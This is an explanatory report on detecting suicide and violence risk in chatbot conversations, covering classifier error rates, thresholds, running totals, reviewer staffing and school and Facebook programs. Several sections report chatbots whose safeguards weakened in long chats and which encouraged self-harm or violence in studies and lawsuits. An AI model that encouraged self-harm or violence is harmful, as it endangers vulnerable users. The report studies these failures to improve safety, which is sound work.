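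For one million users at OpenAI's base rate, the results from the simulated messages imply a precision somewhat below 40 percent. The results from the second set imply about 1 percent, because there would be around 100,000 wrong flags. The difference probably comes from the choice of harmless messages. Those in the simulated set were about topics such as appointments and insurance bills, while those in the second set were probably more closely related to suicide. Most of what people write to ChatGPT is presumably easy to distinguish from a crisis, so the true precision may be closer to the higher figure, but neither test can establish it.

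Small test samples make it harder to predict how many flags a threshold will produce. OpenAI's model wrongly flagged one of 900 harmless simulated messages, but within the margin of error its specificity could be as low as 99.4 percent. It would then produce about 6,000 wrong flags per million users instead of 1,000. A company needs many thousands of harmless conversations in its test data to predict the number of flags.

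Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Verily, also tested Verily's own filter. On the simulated messages, it had 99.0 percent sensitivity and 99.2 percent specificity. They estimate that if 2 percent of messages involved a crisis, about 72 percent of the filter's flags would be right. At 0.15 percent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 16 percent of flags would be right. They conclude that even the best systems will produce many false alarms where crises are rare, and that people need to check the alerts.

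Single messages leave out much of what makes a chat ambiguous. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports results for a detector tested on 662 synthetic conversations of several turns. It had 91 percent sensitivity and no false alarms for self-harm, and 92 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity for harm to others. The 7 percent false-positive rate for harm to others produced few wrong flags in the test because three-quarters of the conversations were unsafe. Among one million ordinary users, it would produce around 70,000. OpenAI's October post gives no base rate for planned violence, so outsiders can't estimate how many correct flags there would be in comparison.

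The most useful test is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. A language model used as a judge had flagged 11 conversations, including all six, so its precision was 55 percent.

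That precision is far above 12 percent, but 1 percent of Ash's conversations were real cases, almost seven times OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent for ChatGPT users. At the lower rate, the same judge would have a precision of about 15 percent. The judge caught all six real cases, but with so few, the margin of error for its sensitivity runs from 54 to 100 percent. The conversations also came from users who had agreed to share data for research, and they may differ from other users.

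The choice of language model as judge also affects the review workload. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models checked the same 3,000 items for a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2 percent, Gemini 12.0 percent and GPT-5 10.7 percent. They agreed on most items, but a company using Claude would have had about 50 percent more flags to review than one using GPT-5.

### Choosing a threshold from the cost of mistakes

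No level of precision is right for every purpose. A company can instead compare what it costs to act unnecessarily with what it costs to do nothing when the danger is real. Call the probability that the danger is real *p*, the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a miss *M*. If the company acts, it can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, it can expect to lose *p* × *M*. It should act when the second loss is larger, which happens when

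*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

How bad a miss is depends on how much good the action would have done. A hotline number might help only a few of the people who see it, but showing it unnecessarily does almost no harm. A police visit might save someone whom nothing else would reach, but it can also do serious harm. The table gives invented judgments about how many unnecessary actions a company would accept to avoid one miss.

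| Action | Unnecessary actions accepted per miss avoided | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline number | 999 | 0.1% |
| Have a person read the conversation | 99 | 1% |
| Notify a trusted contact | 4 | 20% |
| Call the police | 1 | 50% |

People will disagree about the middle column, which is as much a moral judgment as a technical one, but any threshold implies a value for it. A company that sends a conversation to a reviewer only when the danger is more likely than not treats an unnecessary reading as just as bad as a missed chance to help. Few people would defend that view if asked directly.

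The formula uses a probability, but a classifier's score isn't a probability. To estimate the probability of real danger at each range of scores, a company can have trained reviewers read random samples of conversations from each range, including scores too low to produce a flag. Suppose they find real danger in 6 of 1,000 conversations that score between 0.4 and 0.5, and in 15 of 1,000 that score between 0.5 and 0.6. If conversations should go to human review when the probability of danger is at least 1 percent, the threshold should be a score of about 0.5. The company would have to repeat this whenever it changed the classifier.

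The precision of all flags together can mislead a company about where to set the threshold, because it includes conversations with very high scores. Overall precision may be 12 percent when only 1 percent of the conversations just above the threshold involve real danger. If the company wants to review every conversation with more than a 1 percent chance of real danger, that threshold may be correct. Raising it to improve overall precision would drop conversations the company had decided were worth reading.

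Research on suicide prevention also suggests that the accuracy needed depends on the action. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation with specificity fixed at 95 percent. Follow-up contact with patients could be cost-effective if the test found at least 17 percent of cases, while cognitive behavioral therapy required 36 percent. They caution that tests with such low sensitivity would miss most people at risk, who would then not receive the intervention. A company can avoid much of this problem for an inexpensive measure, such as a hotline number, by offering it to everyone who raises the subject.

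The number of reviewers may decide the threshold. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025, clinicians read any conversation that at least one run had flagged and Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. Of these 276 conversations, 45 (16 percent) were real cases. That was more reading than they could sustain, so for the December batch they required three flags out of four. This left 68 conversations to read, of which 35 (51 percent) were real cases.

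The stricter rule may have done little harm. In the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, the researchers found no at-risk user who went without a hotline number or similar resources. But that test measures whether the chatbot responded, not how many of those users would have benefited from a person's attention.

Human review is also a second test that raises precision before the company contacts anyone. If reviewers read all 11,335 flags from the first example, recognized 90 percent of the real cases and correctly dismissed 95 percent of the others, they would pass on 1,215 real cases and 499 wrong ones, a precision of 71 percent. These rates are optimistic guesses. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected crises only slightly better than chance, and a reviewer who sees only the chat lacks much of the information a clinician would ask for. The 71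 percent can't be compared with the 50 percent cutoff for calling the police, because it is the probability of explicit signs of planning, while the cutoff applies to the probability of immediate danger, which is rarer.

### False alarms in schools

American schools have used similar software for years. Thousands of districts monitor what students write on school accounts, with products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework.

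A precision of over one-third is better than in most of the calculations above, but "issue" is a broad term that includes matters much less serious than immediate danger. Gaggle says trained staff remove false positives before it notifies a school, according to the AI Incident Database, although students suing the Lawrence district allege that outside contractors do this work. If the staff check every alert, about two-thirds were wrong even after human review. The district was also badly prepared for the volume. In December 2023, the superintendent apologized to overwhelmed staff and blamed insufficient training, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

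The number of alerts varies widely between schools. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation republished by Value the Markets, reported that about 10 percent of students in Vancouver, Washington, had Gaggle alerts within a year. At an arts school there, about one in four students did. A counselor in the district found even the false alarms somewhat useful because they gave her a reason to meet students she did not know.

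Elsewhere, alerts had much harsher results. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke in a chat with classmates, and Gaggle's software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning. Her parents say in a lawsuit that she was strip-searched and could not speak to them until the next day. Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gave anyone little chance to consider whether she meant it. In effect, a message that met the threshold for an alert also met the threshold for an arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school had not used the product as intended.

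Over four years, nearly 500 alerts to the school safety program in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in serious danger. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic. A company that contacts the authorities too readily can therefore harm people whether or not they are at risk.

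School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Their claim is hard to check because monitoring companies rarely release their false-alarm rates. In September 2024, Gaggle declined to fully answer questions about its service, citing intellectual property, according to an email in MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*. The Lawrence figures are public only because the district kept its own count and a reporter asked for it.

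### Reducing wrong flags without missing more cases

Moving a threshold trades false flags against missed cases, but a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early testing it flagged 48 percent fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Its flags were therefore about twice as likely to be right as those of OpenAI's existing system, which Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* identifies as the baseline for the comparison.

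These figures are consistent, since the same number of correct flags among about half as many flagged images means roughly double the precision. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's alerts on images from real use. If that rate applies to the comparison too, then for every 1,000 images the old system flagged, the new one would flag 520. Both would find about 374 abusive images, but reviewers would see 146 wrongly flagged images instead of 626, a drop of more than three-quarters. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes the 48 percent as a fall in false flags alone, but such a fall could have roughly doubled precision only if almost none of the old flags had been right.

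The results come from OpenAI's own tests, and finding as many abusive images as before doesn't show how many both systems miss. Flagging of conversations about suicide is probably also harder to improve, because two people can write the same sentence about dying and be in very different danger, whereas an abusive image contains what the reviewer needs to see. Still, a company with too many flags to review can try to improve its classifier instead of hiring more people or ignoring more users. OpenAI stresses that people must review the new tool's results, even though most of its flags are right.

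### Whether wrong flags excuse doing nothing

A company could argue from this that it can hardly respond to every flag if seven of every eight are wrong. The strength of that defense depends on the response. It is strong against calling the police on the basis of a score. With the first classifier in this section, nearly 10,000 of every million users could get a police visit each week despite showing no explicit sign of planning suicide. Cases like the one in Tennessee suggest how badly some of those visits would go.

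The defense is a much weaker argument against having a person look. At 12 percent precision, a reviewer finds someone with explicit signs of suicidal planning in about one of every eight flagged conversations, which is a high yield for a few minutes' reading. *aipsy-judge*, written by psychologists, makes the same comparison, saying that a false positive means a human takes "a second look", while a miss means losing what the system exists to protect.

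Having a person review a flagged conversation takes staff time and can also do harm. A stranger reads something private, and users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot. Reviewers who dismiss seven conversations in a row may also dismiss an eighth that needs action. These harms justify a higher threshold than the reviewer's wages alone would, along with limits on who can read what, but they would have to be enormous to justify reviewing nothing.

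Scale is a more serious problem. The estimate of 1.2 million people a week implies about 800 million weekly users, and the first classifier would flag roughly nine million of them. Reviewing each case for one minute would take nearly 4,000 full-time reviewers. Even a perfect classifier would flag 1.2 million people a week, and reviewers would still need to decide whose case to read first. The poor grading of severity that Krishnan and colleagues found may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the wrong flags.

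A company that thinks its self-harm flags are too unreliable to be worth reading can test this by reviewing a random sample of flagged users. If precision is 12 percent, a sample of 500 would include about 60 users with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Slingshot's clinicians read 600 conversations for their audit, so even a small company could manage this.

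## Detecting risk that builds up over weeks of conversation

Someone whose state worsens slowly may never send a message that passes the threshold for a flag. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a user writes five messages in one evening that each score 0.4. A classifier that scores each message separately raises no flag, and the first five messages have no effect on how it scores the sixth. When messages do pass the threshold, a system that handles each flag separately treats a user's 300th flag over several months the same way as the third.

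Earlier messages can also change what a later one means, as when the woman in the invented example asked who might take in her cat. A classifier isn't wrong to score such a question near zero. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a threshold low enough to catch her question would also flag ordinary requests for a pet sitter.

The Raines make a similar point about the chatbot itself in their *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI's rules required GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to "assume best intentions", and that it therefore ignored the evidence he had already given and treated each new message as innocent. OpenAI denies the allegations.

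### What the system has to remember

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes between single messages, conversations, series of conversations, whole accounts, and signals from outside the product. A detector can cover most of these with three levels, which differ mainly in what the company has to store.

| Level | What the system examines | What it must store | What it misses |
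|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One message or image | Nothing once it has the score, unless the company keeps flags | Anything that depends on earlier messages |
| Conversation | The exchange so far | The text, or a short running record of it, until the chat ends | A decline spread over many chats |
| Account | Weeks or months of use | Dated flags, totals or notes tied to one user | What the user does elsewhere |

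*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a conversation-level system that keeps a compact record of the session and updates it as the chat goes on, instead of rereading everything at each turn. The record covers how far the topic has drifted, what the user has disclosed, and whether the chatbot's refusals have softened. The paper evaluates detectors partly by how long they take to detect a problem at a given threshold. This is a sensible measure for suicide risk too, because an alarm that comes a day too late should count as a missed case.

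Account-level detection can use signals that no self-harm classifier would pick up, such as when and how long someone uses the chatbot. The Raines allege that OpenAI's usage data showed Adam spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, often past 2 a.m. Many people use chatbots this much and this late without being in danger, so this is weak evidence on its own, but a sharp change in one person's habits could add to other signs of risk.

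An account still shows only part of a person's history. A banned user who opens a second account starts with no record. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. Storing more data would fill some of these gaps, but privacy law may limit this.

### A running total

A simple way to detect a slow rise is to keep a running total of flags above a normal level. Statisticians call it a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At the end of each week, the system calculates

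new total = old total + this week's flags − normal level

and sets the total to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set height. One bad week may not be enough, but several moderately bad weeks add up.

The example below starts and ends at the weekly rates alleged in the Raine case, which were two or three flags in December 2024 and more than 20 (entered here as 21) by April 2025. **All the counts for the weeks between, from January 5 to March 30, are invented.** The normal level is 4 flags a week.

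| Week ending | Flags | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| December 8 to 29 (four weeks) | 2, 3, 2, 3 (alleged range) | 0 |
| January 5 | 3 | 0 |
| January 12 | 4 | 0 |
| January 19 | 4 | 0 |
| January 26 | 5 | 1 |
| February 2 | 6 | 3 |
| February 9 | 7 | 6 |
| February 16 | 8 | 10 |
| February 23 | 9 | 15 |
| March 2 | 11 | 22 |
| March 9 | 12 | 30 |
| March 16 | 14 | 40 |
| March 23 | 16 | 52 |
| March 30 | 18 | 66 |
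| April 6 | 21 (alleged as over 20) | 83 |
| April 11 | 21 (alleged as over 20) | 100 |

With the alarm height at 10, the alarm goes off on February 16, almost eight weeks before Adam's death. A rule triggered only by more than 20 flags in a single week would have gone off on April 6, five days before he died. The invented weekly counts are probably too low, because the whole series adds up to 169 flags and the complaint alleges 377. If the real numbers rose faster, the alarm would have gone off earlier.

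In this example, the running total would have triggered an alarm on the account weeks before Adam uploaded the last photograph, which the classifier allegedly scored at zero. Perhaps the main advantage of a running total is that it can still flag an account when the classifier badly misjudges a single message.

Raising the alarm earlier leads to more false alarms. To estimate how many, we can imagine 10,000 users who are in no danger but produce some flags, perhaps because they write dark fiction. They get two flags in most weeks and eight in one week out of ten, at random. That averages 2.6 a week, about the rate alleged for Adam in December. The last column shows how many of these users would set off at least one alarm in 19 weeks.

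| Normal level | Alarm height | Alarm in the example | Days before Adam's death | False alarms per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | February 9 | 61 | About 2,100 |
| 4 | 10 | February 16 | 54 | About 420 |
| 4 | 20 | March 2 | 40 | Fewer than 5 |
| 6 | 20 | March 16 | 26 | Almost none |

The first setting raises the alarm a week earlier than the second but produces five times as many false alarms. Doubling the alarm height from 10 to 20 delays the alarm by two weeks but removes nearly all the false alarms. If another 10 users were declining as in the example, about 2 percent of alarms would be correct at a height of 10, compared with at least two-thirds at 20.

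The choice is harder with real users. A novelist's heavy weeks probably come in a row, while she is working on one part of the book. With a normal level of 4, three such weeks bring the total to 12 and five bring it to 20. A nurse who asks about her patients and gets five flags every week would set off the second alarm after ten weeks, even though nothing had changed. The company could prevent the nurse's alarm by setting each user's normal level from their own past, but a person who was already in crisis when they opened the account would then have a very high normal level.

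There is some evidence that flags do cluster. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study from Microsoft, built a detector for eight behaviors in chatbots' replies, such as claiming to have emotions or discouraging human relationships. They ran it on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations with people whose chats showed signs of delusion. After a reply with one of these behaviors, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again, depending on the behavior. (They left out one of the eight because it was too rare.)

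Twenty flags from one long evening are much weaker evidence of a lasting decline than twenty flags from twenty different days. A running total could therefore count flagged days instead of flagged messages. It would then react more slowly to an acute crisis, but the company would need a separate rule for acute crises anyway.

The Microsoft results also support counting flags. The detector flagged 14.9 percent of the replies in the delusion-related chats and 1.5 percent in a sample of ordinary ones, so a harmless chat can contain a single flag, but a high rate is unusual. Akpinar and colleagues, who wanted a way to monitor the product, warn that their detections are not evidence of harm to any individual and should not be used to judge particular users. Anyone using such counts to raise alarms about people would have to test separately whether the alarms identify people in danger.

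To keep a running total, the company needs to store only one number per account and could delete the messages. But the reviewer who receives the alarm needs those messages. If the conversations from January and February are gone, the reviewer can see that the total reached 10 but not what raised it.

### Safeguards that weaken in long chats

A chatbot's safeguards may weaken while a user's risk builds up. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, and said it was working on keeping the model cautious from one chat to the next.

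The admission concerns the chatbot's learned behavior, which weakens in long conversations. A separate classifier that scores each message alone doesn't weaken in this way, since it gives the same text the same score at the start of a chat and 500 messages later. But because it ignores context, it can't connect one message to another. A company that relies on both can end up in a situation where only the chatbot has the whole conversation, and the chatbot is following its rules less well.

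The Raines argue that OpenAI's testing hid the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI published GPT-5's safety results in a document called a system card, which the Raines say suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single prompts. According to their complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in those tests and 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns.

Both figures come from the plaintiffs' reading of the card. The plaintiffs call them success rates for "identifying" such content, which is probably misleading. In an October 2025 addendum to the card, OpenAI says its main measure is whether the model avoided producing disallowed output. If the earlier tests used the same measure, 73.5 percent means that GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer in about one test conversation in four. The figure would not measure how often OpenAI's software detected a user at risk.

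The drop may not be due to length alone, either. In the card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that its standard tests use challenging prompts and cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. If the multi-turn test for GPT-4o was also harder in ways other than length, some of the 26.5-point difference comes from the prompts. The evidence better supports the family's narrower point that a perfect score on single prompts is poor evidence of safety in a product that people talk to for hours.

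OpenAI's later results are higher but uneven. On self-harm instructions, the GPT-5.1 card gives ChatGPT's default model 0.858 for its August 2025 version and 0.943 for its October version, where 1 is a perfect score. In a test with a broader self-harm category, OpenAI reports 0.936 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default in May 2026. These tests leave out safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block a reply, so the complete product may do better. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also added tests in which a simulated user keeps talking to the model, which is closer to what the Raines say was missing.

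### How chatbots respond as a crisis develops

Three studies from 2026 test how chatbots reply in longer exchanges. None tests whether a company's system flagged the user or alerted a person, so good results are not evidence that escalation works.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 810 conversations between chatbots and a language model playing the user. The model played 30 user profiles, each combining one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for at most ten turns each time. Another language model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

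Average scores rose with the number of turns, more steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression. Some conversations showed almost no increase, and in others the chatbot recovered. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, later replies also improved, and the difference was still measurable five turns later. This suggests that catching the problem early helps more than waiting until it is most severe.

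The simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure, and a conversation could end as soon as it got one, so some of the increase reflects the user's persistence rather than the length of the chat. The scores are also noisy, because the judge's ratings correlated with clinicians' ratings at only 0.49, though this was slightly higher than the correlation between the clinicians' own ratings. The researchers also tested the chatbots through developer connections, without the memory or extra safeguards of the consumer apps.

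*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public products instead. The researchers, most of whom work for Singapore's media regulator, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with eight versions of six products. In each conversation, one of six simulated people had either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan. A language model counted harmful behaviors in the replies, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs or helping with the plan, and rated whether the chatbot had recognized how serious the risk was.

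| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors | Conversations in which it fully recognized the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 77–93% | 44–58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 88% |

Grok's result is the most relevant to escalation. Grok detected the risk in most conversations but still responded harmfully in nearly as many. Detection by a chatbot, like an automated flag, doesn't alert a person unless the company has connected it to human review.

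The products also responded differently to a more serious crisis. When the user had a plan, the share of GPT-5.5 conversations with five or more harmful behaviors fell from 23 to 10 percent, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 percent. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful behaviors per conversation. Liao and colleagues caution that their judge may simply react more strongly to explicit content. They also ran the two stages as separate conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether chatbots notice one person moving from thoughts to a plan.

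Real chats look quite different from these simulations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They averaged more than 20,000 messages and 250 conversations each. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, so a system that kept no information from one chat to the next would have missed most of the history.

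Explicit warnings were rare even in this group. A language model searched the logs, and the researchers checked what it found. They confirmed 82 messages with violent thoughts toward others and 69 with suicidal thoughts, or about one suicidal message in 5,700. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. A classifier limited to self-harm would have had very few messages to flag, although one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

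The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 percent of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10 percent. They discouraged violence after only 17 percent of the violent messages. According to the paper's main figure, they encouraged violence after a third of them, though the text also gives 17 percent for encouragement. The paper covers a small group of people who had come to harm, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so these rates can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

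### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, a form of account-level memory for such cases. A model writes a summary when a conversation contains something relevant to a serious safety concern, and ChatGPT can use it if a later conversation raises a related concern. ChatGPT may then withhold details, try to calm the situation or suggest help in response to a request that would seem ordinary on its own. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are separate from the memory feature that personalizes answers.

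OpenAI does not say how long it keeps the notes, which matters for detecting slow declines. If the limit were 30 days, a note from December would be gone by February, when the running total in the example first triggered an alarm. A short period protects people who had one bad night and would not want a lasting record of it, but it also makes a five-month decline look like a series of recent ones.

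OpenAI reports these gains in safe responses on its own difficult test cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The gains within one conversation probably come from new training rather than from the summaries, which are meant to carry information between chats. OpenAI gives no starting rates, but if the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67 percent before, because it can't exceed 100 percent now. If OpenAI means 50 percentage points, it was at most 50 percent. Either way, ChatGPT had been giving unsafe responses in at least a third of these long self-harm tests, about nine months after OpenAI acknowledged the weakness. The tests were deliberately hard, so ordinary conversations would have gone better.

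The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary can affect every later answer that uses it. If a summary mistook a user's story for a real risk, ChatGPT could be oddly cautious for weeks without the user knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but few of those chats would involve a mistaken summary.

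The summaries change only ChatGPT's reply and do not by themselves bring in a person. A test therefore counts as a success if ChatGPT recognizes the pattern, declines the dangerous part of the request and suggests a hotline, even if the user then closes the app and is alone. A reviewer starting a case would need something close to these summaries, which are dated, factual notes about why someone seems to be in danger. A company that can write such notes has done much of the technical work of detecting a slow decline, and sending the most serious ones to a review queue is mostly a question of policy and staff.

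## Getting a flagged conversation to a trained reviewer in time

In April 2026, two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI published an outline of its procedure for having people review its most serious cases. Trained reviewers read flagged cases in context and can dismiss them, act against the account, or pass them on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI says mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult cases.

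The outline is mainly about violence. For self-harm, it mentions human reviewers only for alerts to parents. OpenAI added review for trusted contacts the following month.

OpenAI doesn't say how many reviewers it has, how long cases wait, what the structured criteria are or what share of flags anybody reads. Its public descriptions differ on the last point. In the April outline, OpenAI writes that trained staff assess flagged conversations, and it mentions no exceptions. On its content moderation page, it writes only that its team "may review" flagged content. A help article describes the typical response to problematic content as an automatic warning or a blocked reply, with bans in very few cases. ChatGPT has so many users that staff are very unlikely to read every flag. Perhaps software handles minor flags alone and people read the rest.

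Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, suggests a baseline of about 15 to 30 referrals a year as of summer 2025. The increase is large, but we can infer little about the review queue from it, because 200 referrals could come from 2,000 reviewed conversations or two million.

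### How many reviewers it would take

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If 0.15 percent of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated a year earlier, that is 1.8 million people a week. Spending five minutes reviewing each person's case would take 150,000 hours a week, or 3,750 people working 40 hours each. If reviewers spent a quarter of their time on breaks, training and meetings, the company would need 5,000 reviewers.

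Those figures are for a perfect classifier. The classifier in the earlier example, with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, would flag about 13.6 million people a week, and reading all their cases would take more than 28,000 reviewers.

Software can reduce this in two ways. A slower and more capable model can reread each flagged conversation together with the user's recent chats and discard the obvious mistakes. It can also rank what remains by severity, so that people read only the top of the list. Suppose this second pass keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and discards 95 percent of the wrong ones, and the company then sends the most severe 5 percent to reviewers. (All three rates are invented.)

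| Who gets a five-minute review | People a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the first classifier flags | 13.6 million | 28,300 |
| Everyone still flagged after the second pass | 2.06 million | 4,290 |
| The most severe 5 percent of those | 103,000 | 214 |

A large technology company could easily hire 214 reviewers, and it would need only about 640 even if each case took 15 minutes. The number of flags is therefore a weak excuse for having no human review of self-harm cases.

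In this example, the second pass drops 162,000 people a week who did show explicit signs of planning. The ranking then leaves the conversations of almost two million others unread, and some of those people will be in immediate danger if the model grades severity badly, as the classifiers that Krishnan and colleagues tested did. The assumption that the second pass discards 95 percent of the wrong flags may also be optimistic, because a harmless conversation that the first classifier wrongly flagged probably looks a lot like a crisis.

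A company can check for missed cases by having people read a random sample of those the software set aside. Reading 1,000 a week would take about two full-time reviewers.

### Waiting times near full capacity

A company with enough reviewers for an average week can still keep people waiting, because cases don't arrive evenly and some take much longer than others. The standard formula for a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival is

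average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. As the load gets close to 1, the wait grows very steeply. The table assumes random arrivals and reviews that vary in length around an average of five minutes. The last column gives the result of a similar formula for ten reviewers who share one queue.

| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers |
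|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 48 minutes |

Urgent cases would wait far longer if reviewers were busy 99 percent of the time than if they were busy 80 percent of the time, so a fast response requires some idle time.

Sharing a queue helps because one long case holds up only one of the ten reviewers. Splitting the staff into small teams removes this advantage. If only one reviewer on a shift reads Korean and is busy 90 percent of the time, Korean speakers wait 45 minutes on average, even if English speakers wait three minutes.

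Surges are a bigger risk for large teams than random variation. Ten reviewers can together read 120 cases an hour. If 150 arrive every hour for six hours during the night, 180 will be waiting at the end, and a new case will wait an hour and a half. The wait alone would exceed OpenAI's one-hour target for trusted-contact reviews.

### Facebook's suicide-prevention program

Several years before ChatGPT existed, Facebook built a system in which software sent worrying posts to reviewers, who could alert emergency services. Facebook had long let users report such posts, and in 2017 it began using software to find them as well (Card, 2018, *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*).

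In an engineering post, Facebook (2018) described using one classifier to score the text of a user's post and another to score the comments under it. A further model combined these scores with details such as the time of day, and posts that scored high enough went to trained members of the Community Operations team. If a reviewer thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed them support options, such as helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend. More urgent cases went to a second review, after which Facebook could ask local authorities to check on the user.

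At first, the software wasn't useful to reviewers because it flagged too many harmless posts, such as jokes about having so much homework that the writer wants to die. The engineers had plenty of ordinary posts to train the classifier on but few that resembled a crisis without being one. They found more in the review team's records, among posts that users had reported and reviewers had judged safe. Card writes that training on these posts made the classifier more precise. A chatbot company could likewise train its classifier on conversations its reviewers dismiss, but without reviewers it would have no such records.

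Facebook also used software to decide which reports reviewers saw first. Rosen (2017) says in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that reports marked as needing immediate attention reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. Some of that speed may have come from reviewers deciding faster when the danger was obvious.

The company published several counts of how often the program led to emergency contact:

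| Date | Published figure |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | More than 100 wellness checks in the past month |
| September 2018 | More than 1,000 wellness checks since the program began |
| November 2018 | 3,500 reports in the past year, or about 10 a day |

The last figure comes from Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), and is hard to reconcile with the September count. If both figures measured the same thing and the September one was current, Facebook must have contacted emergency services almost 40 times a day that autumn. More likely, the September count of "more than 1,000" was out of date, or Davis's "reports" included cases that did not end in a check.

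All three figures count Facebook's actions without showing how often they were warranted. The company didn't say how many checks found someone in danger or how many flagged posts reviewers dismissed. Fortune (2017) noted that Facebook had disclosed few technical details. The engineering post three months later explained the classifiers thoroughly but included no error rates. The magazine GOOD described the early response as generally supportive, with some remaining concerns. *Suicide prevention*, a later description of the program by Facebook's parent company, Meta, states that emergency checks have saved lives. That is plausible, but without figures on results, outsiders can't weigh those lives against unnecessary police visits. Facebook also left the European Union out of the program, and Rosen's announcement doesn't explain why.

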